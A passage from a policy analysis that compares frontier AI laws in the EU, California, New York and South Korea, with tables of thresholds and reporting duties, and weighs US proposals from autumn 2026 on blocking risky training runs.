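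New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended text largely follows California's. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies the company and its owners, but not what the company is about to train. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record yet.

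South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety rules cover a model only if it reaches a compute threshold set by decree and meets further conditions, such as using the most advanced technology. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, the fine matters much less than its relations with the ministry.

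| Law | Compute threshold | Before training | By release | After an incident | Who receives the filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice, if the company can foresee crossing the threshold | Safety report, under the code of practice | Report without undue delay | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | No notice of a run | Public report on the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services; the public |
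| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Statement about the company, not the run | Public report on the model | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with further conditions | No notice of a run | No separate notice of release | A response system, with results sent to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT |

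The model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would trigger only the European duties. A model above 10²⁶ could trigger all four laws, but only the AI Office would be entitled to notice before training began. Outside researchers can check California's public reports without waiting for an official to act, so these reports would usefully supplement the EU notice, which may not be made public.

### The American proposals of autumn 2026

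On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Companies that evaluate models would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, which gave them another reason to worry. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

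The word "imminent" would make an early notice almost useless for stopping a project. A model that is still only a training plan can hardly threaten an imminent catastrophe, so the government would probably have to wait until training had finished and tests had found something alarming. It could then go to court, as the antitrust agencies do to stop a merger, but it would face a harder standard of proof. The court requirement would, however, stop officials from blocking a competitor's model for political reasons.

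The next month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

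The government can block a training run only if it hears of the run beforehand, so the plan implies a much earlier notice than anything in the October draft. The notice would also need to contain more than the European one, because an estimate to two significant figures would give officials no basis for a decision, whereas a full risk assessment might. Officials would have no model to test yet, but they could examine the compute, the site's security, the company's forecasts and the behaviour of its previous model.

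The proposed standstill is tied to internal use, which outsiders can rarely observe. Evaluators inside the company could help by recording when staff start using the stronger model. Congress would also have to choose whether the wait expires automatically or lasts until officials decide. The second rule has caused long delays for new chemicals. An authority that had enough testers and oversaw a few dozen developers could decide faster than the EPA, but Congress would have to fund the testers before the first notice arrived.

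The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights.

| Proposal | What the authority could do | When it could act |
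|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, June 2026, in force | Assess a model if the company offers it | Up to 30 days before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Ask a court to block a model | Once it can show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Block risky training | Before or during training |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Keep a model off the market if the developer avoids the testing programme | Before release |

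David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that a company shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to burden its competitors. The charge has some merit, because on-site evaluators and repeated assessments cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one, and Anthropic's own draft would have removed some state duties. But a power to block training would first affect the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic, and a high threshold would spare most small firms. The charge is more convincing against the October draft, which offered the industry relief from state law in return for a federal power that officials could seldom use. Lawmakers can test Amodei's sincerity by checking whether the text Anthropic's lobbyists bring them includes the power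 to block training.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. According to Uuk's newsletter, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, unpassed bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and his June order rejected compulsory clearance. For now, state law requires American developers to publish reports and disclose some incidents, but no federal rule requires them to notify the government before they train a model.
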